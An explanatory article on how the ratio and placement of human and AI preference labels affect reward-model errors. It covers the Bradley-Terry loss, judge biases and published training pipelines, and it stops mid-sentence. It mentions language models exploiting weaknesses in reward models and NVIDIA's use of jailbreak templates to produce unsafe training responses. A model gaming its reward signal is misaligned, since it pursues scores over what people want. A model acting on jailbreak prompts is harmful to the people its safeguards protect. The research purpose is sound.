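# Mixing Human and AI Preference Labels: How the Ratio and Placement Affect Reward Model Errors

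## Preference labels, reward models and the two sources of labels

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how good people would find the response. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tact. A reward model learns from preference labels, each a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

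People gave nearly all of these judgements in the early systems. Language models now often give them instead, largely because of price. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimates that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Human labels are still used, though the exact balance in the latest models is unknown, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook. A developer with many AI labels and money for a few human ones has to decide how many human labels to buy and how to use them. Both decisions affect the mistakes the reward model makes.

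### From one label to a trained language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset of human feedback. A user asks who the South African president is. An older Google model answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a current source. The annotator prefers GPT-4's answer, and that choice is one preference label.

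To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and add a layer that outputs a single score. Call the scores r(A) for the Ramaphosa answer and r(B) for the Zuma answer. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from 1952 that the probability of preferring A depends only on the difference in scores:

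P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label it received:

loss = −log P(preferred response beats the other)

Suppose r(A) is 1.4 and r(B) is 0.4. The difference d is 1.0, the probability that A is preferred is 0.73, and the loss for the label "A" is 0.31. If the annotator had picked B, the loss would be 1.31. Training shifts the scores to lower the average loss, and each label pulls on d with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite label. The pull is 0.27 for the label "A" and 0.73 for the label "B", so if A is correct, a mistaken label pulls almost three times as hard as a correct one. If 73% of a large group of annotators chose A, the pulls would cancel at d = 1.0. Score differences therefore reflect how divided the labels are. When the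 labels are unanimous, the difference keeps growing until it reaches the limits of the model or training ends.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the responses that score well. The objective also subtracts a penalty, with strength τ, for moving away from the starting model. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that without this penalty, the language model may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

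Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The exact solution to the penalised objective is the starting model's probability for each response, multiplied by e^(r/τ) and rescaled. Solving for r gives τ times the log of the new probability over the old one, plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores. DPO substitutes this expression for the score and trains the language model on the same loss. A wrong label enters the formula in the same way, so DPO experiments also provide evidence about mixing labels, though less directly.

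Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same pipeline and formulas, but AI labels replace some or all of the human ones.

### How people label, and how often they disagree

An annotator usually sees the two responses side by side and picks a point on a scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie option. Developers often reduce this rating to "A" or "B" before training.

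Collecting preference labels carefully takes a lot of work. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA gathered labels on about 40,000 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair and wrote a sentence or two of justification, and they could not use language models. The team then kept the three annotations that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those lay more than two points apart. The remaining labels had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such a high figure is expected after filtering out disagreement. In the predecessor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), filtering and review raised kappa for helpfulness ratings from 0.465 to 0.706.

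Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the unfiltered annotations. Annotators disagreed about which response was better, with at least one holding more than a slight preference, on 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in another dataset, MultiPref. The team coded a sample of cases by cause and found differing tastes in length in 38% to 44% of them and vague prompts in about a fifth. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Most of the disagreement comes from people wanting different things. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) concludes that the rule for aggregating votes determines whose reading of a prompt the reward model learns.

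Experts disagree too. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts on each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the paper treats that figure as a practical ceiling for any model trained on the labels. That ceiling is too low. If the experts are interchangeable, a model that always picked the report most experts prefer would match a single expert between 71% and 83% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is distributed across pairs. It could reach 92% against the majority vote of three, which is the label the dataset stores. Even a perfect reward model may therefore get a mediocre score on labels like these.

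People also don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but one would expect people to change their minds more often on close calls.

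Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model this simply. Let p be the fraction of the population that prefers A. An attentive annotator's label is one random draw from that population, and an inattentive annotator's label is a coin toss. If annotators pay attention with probability η, the chance of the label "A" is ηp + (1 − η)/2. With p = 0.8 and η = 0.9, this is 0.77. The coin tosses reduce the score difference that fits the labels from 1.39 to 1.21 but don't change which response scores higher. In this model, each pair has a value of p rather than a true label, and a single human label is a noisy measurement of p. In studies that call human labels "trusted", the word means that the labels are treated as the target the reward model should match.

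### How an AI judge labels

An AI judge is a language model with a labelling prompt. Lee and colleagues built their prompt from instructions, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate responses, and a closing line for the judge to complete. The instructions ranged from a bare question about which response is better to guidelines like those a human annotator would get. In Constitutional AI, an earlier method from the AI company Anthropic, the instructions contain written principles. On summaries, giving the judge detailed instructions and asking it to reason before answering raised agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 78.0%.

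The judge's answer can become a hard label, which records only the winner, or a soft label, which records a probability for each response. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities the judge gave to the tokens "1" and "2" and rescaled them to sum to one. They also ran every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results, because the order alone can change the judge's answer.

Suppose the judge gives the Ramaphosa answer 0.9 when it stands first and 0.5 when it stands second. Averaging the two gives a soft label of 0.7. At the earlier score difference of 1.0, the loss is 0.7 × 0.31 + 0.3 × 1.31 = 0.61. The loss is smallest at a difference of 0.85, so training pulls the two scores slightly closer together. A hard label on the same pair would push them further apart. A soft label of 0.7 does not necessarily mean that 70% of people would choose that answer.

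Order effects can also be reduced without averaging. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, let the judge call a pair equal and had it reflect on each criterion before giving a verdict. Together the two changes cut the disagreement between orderings by 44% to 65%. The team did not test whether they also brought the verdicts closer to human ones.

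AI judges can be biased in several ways. Length bias is the tendency to prefer longer responses regardless of quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines position bias as the tendency to favour a response for its place in the order rather than its quality. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures self-preference with the response held fixed, so that a model does not look biased merely because it writes strong answers.

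The standard measure of a judge is its agreement rate, which is how often its label matches the human label on the same pair. Lee and colleagues compared their judge's 78% with an estimated 73% to 77% agreement between people. This comparison favors the judge, because they had kept only the summaries on which the human annotator was confident. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, the newest released in March 2026. On MT-Bench, where experts say which answer they prefer, every judge scored between 79% and 85%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro barely beat OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, by 84.9% to 83.2%. On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, Gemini scored 96% and GPT-4o scored 67%. Judges have improved greatly at identifying correct answers but hardly at all at matching human preferences, as one would expect if much of the remaining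 disagreement is noise in the human labels.

The paper also warns that raw agreement ignores chance. Gemini's agreement rate is 84.9%, but its Cohen's kappa is only 0.51. With two equally common outcomes, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Part of the difference probably comes from ties, which the agreement rate leaves out.

An agreement rate also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a judge makes. Suppose two judges each agree with people 80% of the time. One makes random errors, unrelated to what the responses contain, while the other's errors come from a systematic bias toward longer responses. With enough labels, the random errors largely average out, but more labels from the biased judge strengthen the reward model's preference for longer responses.

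### Human share and placement

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs, 2,000 of which involve safety prompts (requests where a bad answer could do harm). The budget covers 1,000 human labels, and an AI judge labels the other 9,000 pairs.

If the developer spreads the human labels at random, about 200 of them are on safety prompts, and people supply a tenth of the labels on every topic while the AI supplies the rest. Pooling means training on all these labels as if they were one kind of data.

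The developer could instead use all 1,000 human labels on safety prompts. People would still supply a tenth of the dataset's labels, including half of the safety labels and none of the others. If the judge favours long answers to cooking questions, no human label in the training data contradicts it.

The developer could instead hold back all 1,000 human labels for validation and train the reward model on only the 9,000 AI labels. The human labels then do not directly affect the reward model's scores, but the developer can use them to estimate how often the model agrees with people, to within about three percentage points, and to choose between several candidate models.

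The human share is the fraction of training labels that come from people. It is 10% when the human labels are spread randomly or assigned to the safety prompts, and zero when they are used only for validation. Placement means which examples get human labels, and whether those labels train the reward model, correct the AI labels, select between models or validate the result. The human labels cost the same in all three cases, so a finding that "10% human labels is enough" means little unless the reader knows which examples got those labels and how they were used.

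### Four ways to judge the result

Accuracy is the fraction of held-out pairs with trusted human labels on which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. It depends only on the order of the two scores in each pair.

Calibration is how closely the probabilities implied by the scores match how often people prefer each response. In a well-calibrated model, when two responses' scores differ by 1.0, people choose the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. Doubling every score would leave accuracy unchanged but raise the implied probability for those pairs to 88%.

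Inherited bias is a tendency the reward model learns from its labels, such as giving longer responses extra points that people would not give. Accuracy may not reveal it, because the longer response is often also the better one.

A reward model makes an exploitable error when it gives a high score to a response that people would think poor and that optimisation can lead a language model to write. A held-out test set contains responses from existing models, but training moves the language model away from those and towards whatever scores highest. A flaw that affects one ordinary response in ten thousand therefore barely changes measured accuracy, but can still shape much of what the trained model writes. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

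## How published training pipelines divide labels between people and AI

Few developers publish how many of their preference labels come from people. Those that do usually divide the labels by subject, a pattern Anthropic set in 2022. People judge general helpfulness, while models or automatic rules supply the labels on safety and other special topics.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels on harm. Crowdworkers still compared pairs of responses for helpfulness, as in Anthropic's earlier work, while a language model made all the harmlessness labels using 16 written principles.

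Each of these labels began with a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 such prompts, and a model wrote another 140,335 in the same style. An early version of the assistant gave two responses to each prompt. The judge, a pretrained language model, received some worked examples, the conversation, one principle drawn at random and the two responses as options A and B. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

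The team used the judge's rescaled probabilities for the two options as a soft label. Drawing a different principle each time made the reward model noticeably more robust than using one principle throughout.

With one comparison per prompt, this gave 182,831 AI labels. The team combined them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both sets. The human share was therefore 42.5% overall, but 100% on helpfulness and zero on harmlessness. The 42.5% followed from the number of prompts of each kind, and nobody chose it as a good ratio. Bai and colleagues explain that they could have mixed human and AI labels on both subjects but left out the human harm labels to demonstrate the method. People still influenced the harm labels by writing the principles, the worked examples and almost a quarter of the prompts.

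In a second version, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing. The reasoning typically ended by naming a winner, so the probability that followed was near 0 or 1 even when the choice was close. Assistants trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. The team then clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a set range to the nearest end of it. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, but 40% to 60% helped more, and the team kept it for the main results.

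Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.99 fits best when the two scores differ by 4.6, a label of 0.8 when they differ by 1.4, and a label of 0.6 when they differ by 0.4. By shrinking the difference, this correction leaves the assistant less to gain from making a harmless answer ever more emphatic.

Clamping also changes the balance between human and AI labels, though Bai and colleagues don't present it as a way of reweighting them. A label's pull on a pair's scores equals the gap between the label and the probability the reward model currently implies. At the start of training that probability is about 0.5, so a clamped label of 0.6 has a pull of 0.1. Anthropic recorded each human label as a win for one side, which gives it a pull of 0.5. The 182,831 clamped labels therefore start with about the same total pull as 36,600 human labels. Weighted this way, the human share starts at about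 79%, although people supplied only 42.5% of the labels.

Almost every clamped label ends up at 0.4 or 0.6, so the labels no longer distinguish near-certainty from a mild preference. The version without step-by-step reasoning didn't need clamping. Its soft labels were fairly well calibrated, and they worked much better than hard labels.

In the final tests, crowdworkers found the assistants trained on AI harm labels less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained on human harm labels. Other differences may have contributed to this result, so it doesn't show that the AI labels were better. Anthropic had collected the human harm labels earlier, under instructions that tended to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the final tests, it told crowdworkers to prefer responses that engaged with the request and explained any objection. Bai and colleagues suspect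 that this change lowered the scores of the assistants trained on human labels. The two groups also began reinforcement learning from different models, one already trained on corrected answers and the other only pretrained.

### Open recipes without human labels

Constitutional AI used an AI judge for one fairly narrow question. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that GPT-4 was the first language model that could judge responses reliably in general, and that a human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, while an AI one costs less than a cent. That gap is much wider than the tenfold one Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023. The difference in cost made recipes with no human labels attractive to anyone outside the largest companies.

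The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published one such recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024), whose first author is also Lambert. For each prompt, the team sampled responses from four models. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The team used the response with the highest average as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.

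If the four averages are 4.5, 4.25, 3.5 and 2.0, the final pair might be 4.5 against 4.25 or 4.5 against 2.0, and the training label is the same in both cases. Unlike Anthropic's soft labels, this label doesn't record how close the judge's scores were.

The final mix holds 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model. None of the listed sources is a set of human labels. At Lambert's prices, human labels for the smaller mix would have cost roughly $270,000 to $2.7 million, and AI labels under $3,000. The team chose the mix by average benchmark performance. It trained with DPO, so there is no separate reward model to test. Its published mixing experiments vary where the prompts come from but don't test whether adding human labels would help.

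The institute's later recipe, *Olmo 3* (2025), gets its preference signal from how it builds the pairs. The team had found that further training on reasoning written by Alibaba's Qwen3 32B made its own model worse. The team then paired that reasoning with deliberately poorer responses and used DPO to train the model to prefer the Qwen3 32B reasoning. This method, called delta learning, relies on the gap in quality between the two responses, so neither has to be excellent.

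Labels like these can be called "constructed labels". The developer decides in advance which response should win. No person compares the responses, and the method doesn't need an AI judge to compare them, so the labels don't fit neatly into the division between human and AI. If the developer's assumption is wrong for a pair, the label is wrong too, and such errors may correlate with whatever feature separates the two ways of writing responses.

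### NVIDIA's mixed pipelines

NVIDIA has published the most detail on recent pipelines that use human labels. The clearest figures are in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trained a reward model on 82,000 pairs. People labelled about 10,000 of these from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3. The rest, about 36,000 by subtraction, appear to be constructed pairs, which would make the human share about 56%.

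NVIDIA built these pairs with two versions of a DeepSeek model. It rewrote a prompt to be slightly off-topic, had the stronger version answer the rewritten prompt, and used the result as the bad answer to the original. The good answer came from the weaker version, which answered the original prompt. If the original prompt was about keeping basil alive indoors, the bad answer might be an excellent explanation of how to dry basil.

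The design keeps the reward model from succeeding just by recognising which answer came from the stronger model. The team considers this essential because bad answers from a weak model would be too easy to spot. The team also asked strong models to write subtly wrong answers to the original prompts, but that didn't work.

When building this dataset, NVIDIA removed roughly 4,000 HelpSteer3 pairs that annotators had rated as about equal. Those labels would have pulled the two responses' scores closer together. NVIDIA also describes the reward model as trained on "pairwise human preference data", although over two-fifths of the pairs seem to have no human preference behind them. This description can mislead, so anyone working out the human share has to go through the list of sources.

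In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), another NVIDIA team instead trained a generative reward model, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them. The human labels came from HelpSteer3 and a public dataset of about 140,000 votes by users of Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. NVIDIA used only the part of the Arena data with terms suitable for commercial use and doesn't give its size.

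The team constructed the safety labels, using candidate responses from five open models. For a harmful prompt, the preferred response was safe and the rejected one was unsafe. The team obtained the unsafe responses by using jailbreak templates (wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards) or by asking directly and using a classifier to pick out the harmful outputs. For a harmless prompt, the preferred response was a normal answer and the rejected one was a needless refusal. As in Anthropic's split three years earlier, people covered general quality and an automatic process covered harm. The team did not disclose the relative size of the two parts.

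This reward model is penalised for the absolute distance between its predicted ratings and the recorded ones, and for bad formatting, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss is logarithmic. The two therefore handle conflicting labels differently. If 40% of the labels on a type of pair are human and favour A, and 60% are AI labels and favour B, a Bradley-Terry model would settle on a modest preference for B, with a score difference of 0.4. Under absolute distance, the best prediction is the median label, so the model would predict the AI rating and the human labels would have no effect. NVIDIA's division by subject makes such conflicts less likely, because the two sources mostly label different kinds of prompt.

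NVIDIA reused this blend in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it lists HelpSteer3, parts of the Arena data and some newer human preference data. All of these labels come from people, but NVIDIA again gives no counts. Written principles now guide the reward model on safety and on how the assistant describes itself. The reward model receives these principles when it scores a response, so NVIDIA can change what the model rewards without collecting new labels. In Constitutional AI, principles instead shaped the labels used to train the reward model.

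The newest reports give less detail about labels. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains that NVIDIA enlarged both the reward model and its training data because more capable language models were increasingly exploiting weaknesses in smaller reward models, but it doesn't break the data down by source. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) mentions "newly collected preference data" in a blend that otherwise resembles Ultra's, but doesn't indicate how much there is or who labelled it.

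Most leading commercial developers disclose even less. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that most of them don't release their preference pairs, and in 2026 Lambert described the balance in the latest models as unknown. The table treats those ratios as undisclosed.

| Developer and source | Date | Human labels | AI or constructed labels | What each source covers | What the developer measured |
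|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Bai and colleagues | Dec 2022 | 135,296 | 182,831 AI labels | People: helpfulness. AI: harmlessness | Crowdworkers' comparisons of the trained assistants |
| Allen Institute for AI, *Tulu 3* | Nov 2024 | None listed | 271,409 pairs (8B model) or 334,302 (70B model) | AI: general chat, instruction-following and other skills | Average benchmark score after DPO |
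| Allen Institute for AI, *Olmo 3* | Dec 2025 | Method requires none | Constructed pairs | Constructed: reasoning | Gains beyond supervised training |
| NVIDIA, *Nemotron-Cascade* | Dec 2025 | About 46,000 | About 36,000 constructed (by subtraction) | People: general, science, code, multilingual. Constructed: on-topic against off-topic answers | Reward model accuracy, then benchmarks for the language model |
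| NVIDIA, *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Dec 2025 | HelpSteer3 and part of the Arena data; total undisclosed | Constructed pairs; number undisclosed | People: general quality. Constructed: harm and needless refusals | Reward model accuracy on two public benchmarks and an internal set |
| NVIDIA, *Nemotron 3 Super* | Apr 2026 | HelpSteer3, parts of the Arena data and newer labels; total undisclosed | None listed | People: general quality. Written principles: safety and identity | Benchmarks for the language model |
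| NVIDIA, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Jun 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Internal chat benchmarks |
| Most leading commercial developers, per Djuhera and colleagues | 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No measurement tied to a known ratio |

### Why these pipelines can't isolate the effect of the ratio

Comparing the human shares in the table with the quality of the resulting models would be nearly meaningless, because almost everything else also changes from one row to the next.

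The starting model alone makes a large difference to a reward model's accuracy. The Nemotron-Cascade team compared several starting models for its reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer. Accuracy rose from 92.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model to 95.2% with a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. The smaller models' scores also depended more on style and less on overall quality. One 14-billion-parameter model scored 91.7% with its reasoning mode off and 46.4%, worse than guessing, with it on. A three-point gap between two developers' reward models may therefore be unrelated to their labels.

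A starting model may also have been trained on preference data already. WorldPM, one of the starting models NVIDIA tried, had been trained on about 15 million preference pairs. It did better than an ordinary model of the same size early in training but finished at 94.1%, slightly behind it. A human share calculated from the final 82,000 pairs leaves out those 15 million.

The number of labels is also a poor measure of how much information they contain. The Tülu 3 team enlarged a dataset from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by forming more pairs from the same prompts and responses, and average performance barely changed. Adding new prompts did improve performance. If the first 64,000 labels had been human and the rest had come from an AI judge, the human share would have fallen from 100% to 17% with little new material for the model to learn from.

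Chance also affects scores. The Tülu 3 team repeated an earlier training stage on its 70-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the random seed, and the average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. The 14 preference mixes it reports for the smaller model span a narrower range, from 60.5 to 62.3. The smaller model's score varied by only 0.3 points across seeds, so the differences between mixes may well be real. But a single training run of a large model is weak evidence for any particular recipe.

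Djuhera and colleagues removed some of these problems by training the same models in the same way on five open datasets. The AI-labelled Tülu 3 preference data raised the average benchmark score by 3.9 points for one model and 3.0 for another, while the human-labelled HelpSteer raised it by less than half a point for either. This difference doesn't clearly favour AI labels, because HelpSteer is also far smaller and covers different subjects. An AI judge rated 35% of its prompts as average or worse. Many of the benchmarks also test mathematics, code or factual knowledge, which probably don't depend mainly on general preferences about helpfulness.

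The same study raises doubts about label quality. Djuhera and colleagues scored every pair with an independent reward model, and its preference matched the recorded one only 70% to 80% of the time in four of the five datasets, including HelpSteer and the AI-labelled sets. Some of the disagreement must be the checking model's error, and some probably reflects pairs with no clear winner. Even so, published ratios don't distinguish a 50% human share of careful labels from a 50% share of careless ones.

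Developers also measure success differently. Anthropic asked crowdworkers which assistant they preferred, the Allen Institute averaged benchmark scores, and NVIDIA tested the reward model directly. These measures can conflict even within one project. The Nemotron-Cascade team found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor language models, but the highest-scoring reward model didn't necessarily produce the best one.

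The known ratios mostly reflect what was available. Anthropic's came from its stock of prompts, and NVIDIA's 56% seems to come from using all the suitable HelpSteer data and then adding to it. A developer's choice of ratio is therefore weak evidence that the ratio works well. To isolate the ratio's effect, an experiment has to keep the prompts, response pairs and starting model the same and change only who labels a known fraction of the pairs. Controlled comparisons of RLAIF with human feedback do this for the all-human and all-AI extremes.

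### The shortage of open human preference data

Such experiments need human labels, and few are public. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody has released an open model with its full human preference data and an account of how they collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases. HelpSteer3 comes close to what researchers need because Wang and colleagues published both the labels and the collection procedure, but it has only about 40,000 pairs, less than a third as many as Anthropic's 2022 human helpfulness comparisons.

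Cost explains much of the shortage. Lambert describes a small contract with a data vendor as costing about $500,000 and lasting six weeks, and says much of the data in the early batches will probably be thrown away. Larger efforts cost millions. Default contract terms often forbid the buyer from releasing the data. Human labels can also go out of date, because they are most useful when the responses come from a recent version of the model in training. A team that isn't ready to use a batch when it arrives may have paid for judgements of responses its model no longer writes.

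Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their data private. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI labels perform about as well. The companies may have better human labels than academics can afford, or, as Lambert suggests, their advantage may come from the prompts and indirect user feedback. Outsiders can't tell which without the companies' data.

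The shortage also means that supposedly separate projects share human labels. Nemotron-Cascade, Nemotron 3 Nano, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Nemotron 3 Super all use HelpSteer3. If HelpSteer3's annotators had an unusual preference for long explanations, for example, all four could inherit it, and agreement between their reward models would be poor evidence that the preference is widely shared. Lambert knows of no study that has determined the best balance of human and AI labels across all domains, and connects this gap to how hard it is for academics to get good human data.

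## What a given share of human labels does in theory

The published recipes change too many things at once to isolate the effect of the share of human labels. But the Bradley-Terry loss is simple enough that we can work out what effect the share should have under ideal conditions. The percentages in the examples are illustrations unless they come from a named study.

### The pooled probability

Take one kind of pair, such as a concise answer against a long answer to a factual question. Let p be the probability that a human label favours the concise answer, a the probability that an AI label does, and h the human share among the labels on pairs of this kind. A label picked at random is human with probability h, so the probability that it favours the concise answer is

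q = h × p + (1 − h) × a

The loss ignores who gave each label, so a reward model trained on pooled human and AI labels learns q, the share of all labels for a pair that prefer the first response. The difference between the two responses' scores settles at log(q / (1 − q)). Most pairs have only one label, so in practice the model learns q by treating similar pairs alike.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the logistic loss among those whose minimum recovers the exact label probability. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves that with enough comparisons, a reward model's scores converge on the rewards behind the labels, up to a constant. So if the labels come from a mixture of people and an AI judge, the model recovers the mixture.

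AI labels can distort q even when the judge agrees with the majority. Suppose 70% of people prefer the concise answer and the judge picks it every time, so a = 1. With a 20% human share, q is 0.94. The two answers are still ranked in the right order, but their scores differ by 2.75 instead of the 0.85 that human labels alone would give.

### Random errors shrink the score difference

Suppose people prefer response A 90% of the time, and random mistakes reverse 20% of the labels. The fraction of labels favouring A is then 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74. The score difference falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher.

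*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the general version of this formula, (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), where e is the fraction of labels reversed. Rearranging it shows that random errors multiply p's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e, so the majority preference stays the same as long as e is below one half.

If the judge makes random errors and the humans make none, the human share changes the overall error rate e but not which response scores higher. When the judge reverses a quarter of its labels, A scores higher by 0.85 with no human labels, 1.05 with a 20% human share and 1.39 with a 50% share.

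Label errors shrink large score differences proportionally more than small ones. When errors reverse 20% of the labels, a 60% preference keeps 59% of its score difference, while a 99% preference keeps only 29%. No difference can exceed 1.39 at that error rate, so the reward model has trouble distinguishing a slightly flawed response from a terrible one.

Sun and colleagues argue that a developer only needs a reward that ranks responses in the right order, since any such reward has the same best response. That is true for choosing among finished responses, but reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model also depends on the size of the reward differences. With the penalty strength τ at 1, a difference of 2.20 multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by nine, and a difference of 1.05 multiplies them by less than three. A developer could lower τ to compensate,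 but the differences would still be shrunk unevenly.

Random errors also raise the number of labels needed. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that if the error rate e is known and the loss corrects for it, training takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would with clean ones. That is 2.8 times as many at a 20% error rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

Experimental results are broadly consistent with the theory. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The models followed the same scaling trend but seemed to need more comparisons before it emerged clearly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that accuracy declined gradually as random labels replaced 25%, 50% and 75% of the originals.

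With limited data, accuracy can still fall sharply. Nishimori and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with labels that tended to favour the larger digit. Accuracy fell from 89.8% with no added errors to 58.3% when they reversed 40% of the labels. By Chowdhury and colleagues' formula, 10,000 labels with 40% reversed are worth only about 400 clean ones. Lack of data can't fully explain the drop, because a different loss function reached 70.8% on labels with the same error rate.

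Real mistakes are rarely spread evenly across pairs. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators err more often when two responses are close in quality. This doesn't change the order either, as long as the correct label is still more likely than the wrong one on every pair.

### Systematic bias can reverse the order

Now suppose people prefer the concise answer 70% of the time, while the judge, which likes long answers, prefers it only 40% of the time. With a 20% human share,

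q = 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.46

The reward model scores the long answer higher, and adding more labels in the same proportions only makes that result more certain. When q is 0.5, the model ranks the answers correctly only if h is above 1/3.

In general, when people favour a response and the judge opposes it, the human share has to exceed

(0.5 − a) / (p − a)

This is the judge's distance from 50% divided by the sum of the judge's and people's distances.

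| People who prefer the concise answer | Judge's preference for the concise answer | Human share needed for the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 55% | Any, including zero |
| 70% | 45% | Above 20% |
| 70% | 40% | Above 33% |
| 70% | 10% | Above 67% |
| 90% | 40% | Above 20% |
| 55% | 40% | Above 67% |

No human share below 100% is safe for every kind of pair. The share needed depends on how biased the judge is on a given kind of pair and how much people agree about it. Where 90% of people agree, a 56% human share is enough even if the judge is always wrong. The share needed approaches 100% as people approach an even split, but mistakes on nearly even pairs matter less because almost half of people prefer the response that wrongly wins.

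Soft labels can lower the human share required. In the 70% example, the human share has to exceed 71% if the judge always picks the long answer and records a hard label. It only has to exceed 33% if the developer clamps the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%, as Anthropic did for Constitutional AI.

The judge's bias may be hard to detect from its overall agreement rate. Two people picked at random would agree on these concise-against-long pairs 58% of the time, while a person and the judge would agree 46% of the time. If such pairs make up a tenth of the dataset and the judge's probabilities match people's everywhere else, the bias lowers overall agreement by 1.2 percentage points.

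Even a judge that is well calibrated on average can be wrong about which response people prefer on some pairs. Suppose the judge gives response A a 60% chance on a large group of pairs. On half of them, 80% of people prefer A, and on the other half only 40% do. The judge is perfectly calibrated across the group, but on the second half more than 50% of the labels must be human for the mix to favor response B, which most people prefer. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that selecting which pairs to label can make this worse, because errors that cancel across the original collection may not cancel in the selected one.

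Some theoretical results on noisy labels apply less widely than they appear to. Nishimori and colleagues prove that one-sided errors are equivalent to symmetric errors at the average rate, but the proof assumes that error rates stay below one half and don't depend on the responses' content. One of their examples, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's, violates both assumptions. If GPT-4's response is better 80% of the time, this annotator's average error rate is only 20%, but a reward model that can recognise GPT-4's style will learn to prefer GPT-4's response every time, including the 20% of cases where it is worse.

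Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) reach the same practical conclusion in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, warning that adding a few human comparisons to a large set of AI labels doesn't generally correct the bias. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the pooled loss in *ABC-Align* as biased unless the AI labels are perfect. That condition is slightly too strict for preference labels, because the AI judge only has to match the probability that people prefer each response, not every individual choice.

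### More AI labels reduce variance but not bias

A small set of human labels gives an uncertain estimate of what people prefer. Adding AI labels reduces the estimate's variance but moves it towards the AI judge's preference.

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, give a formula for the simplest case, estimating an average from n real and m surrogate data points:

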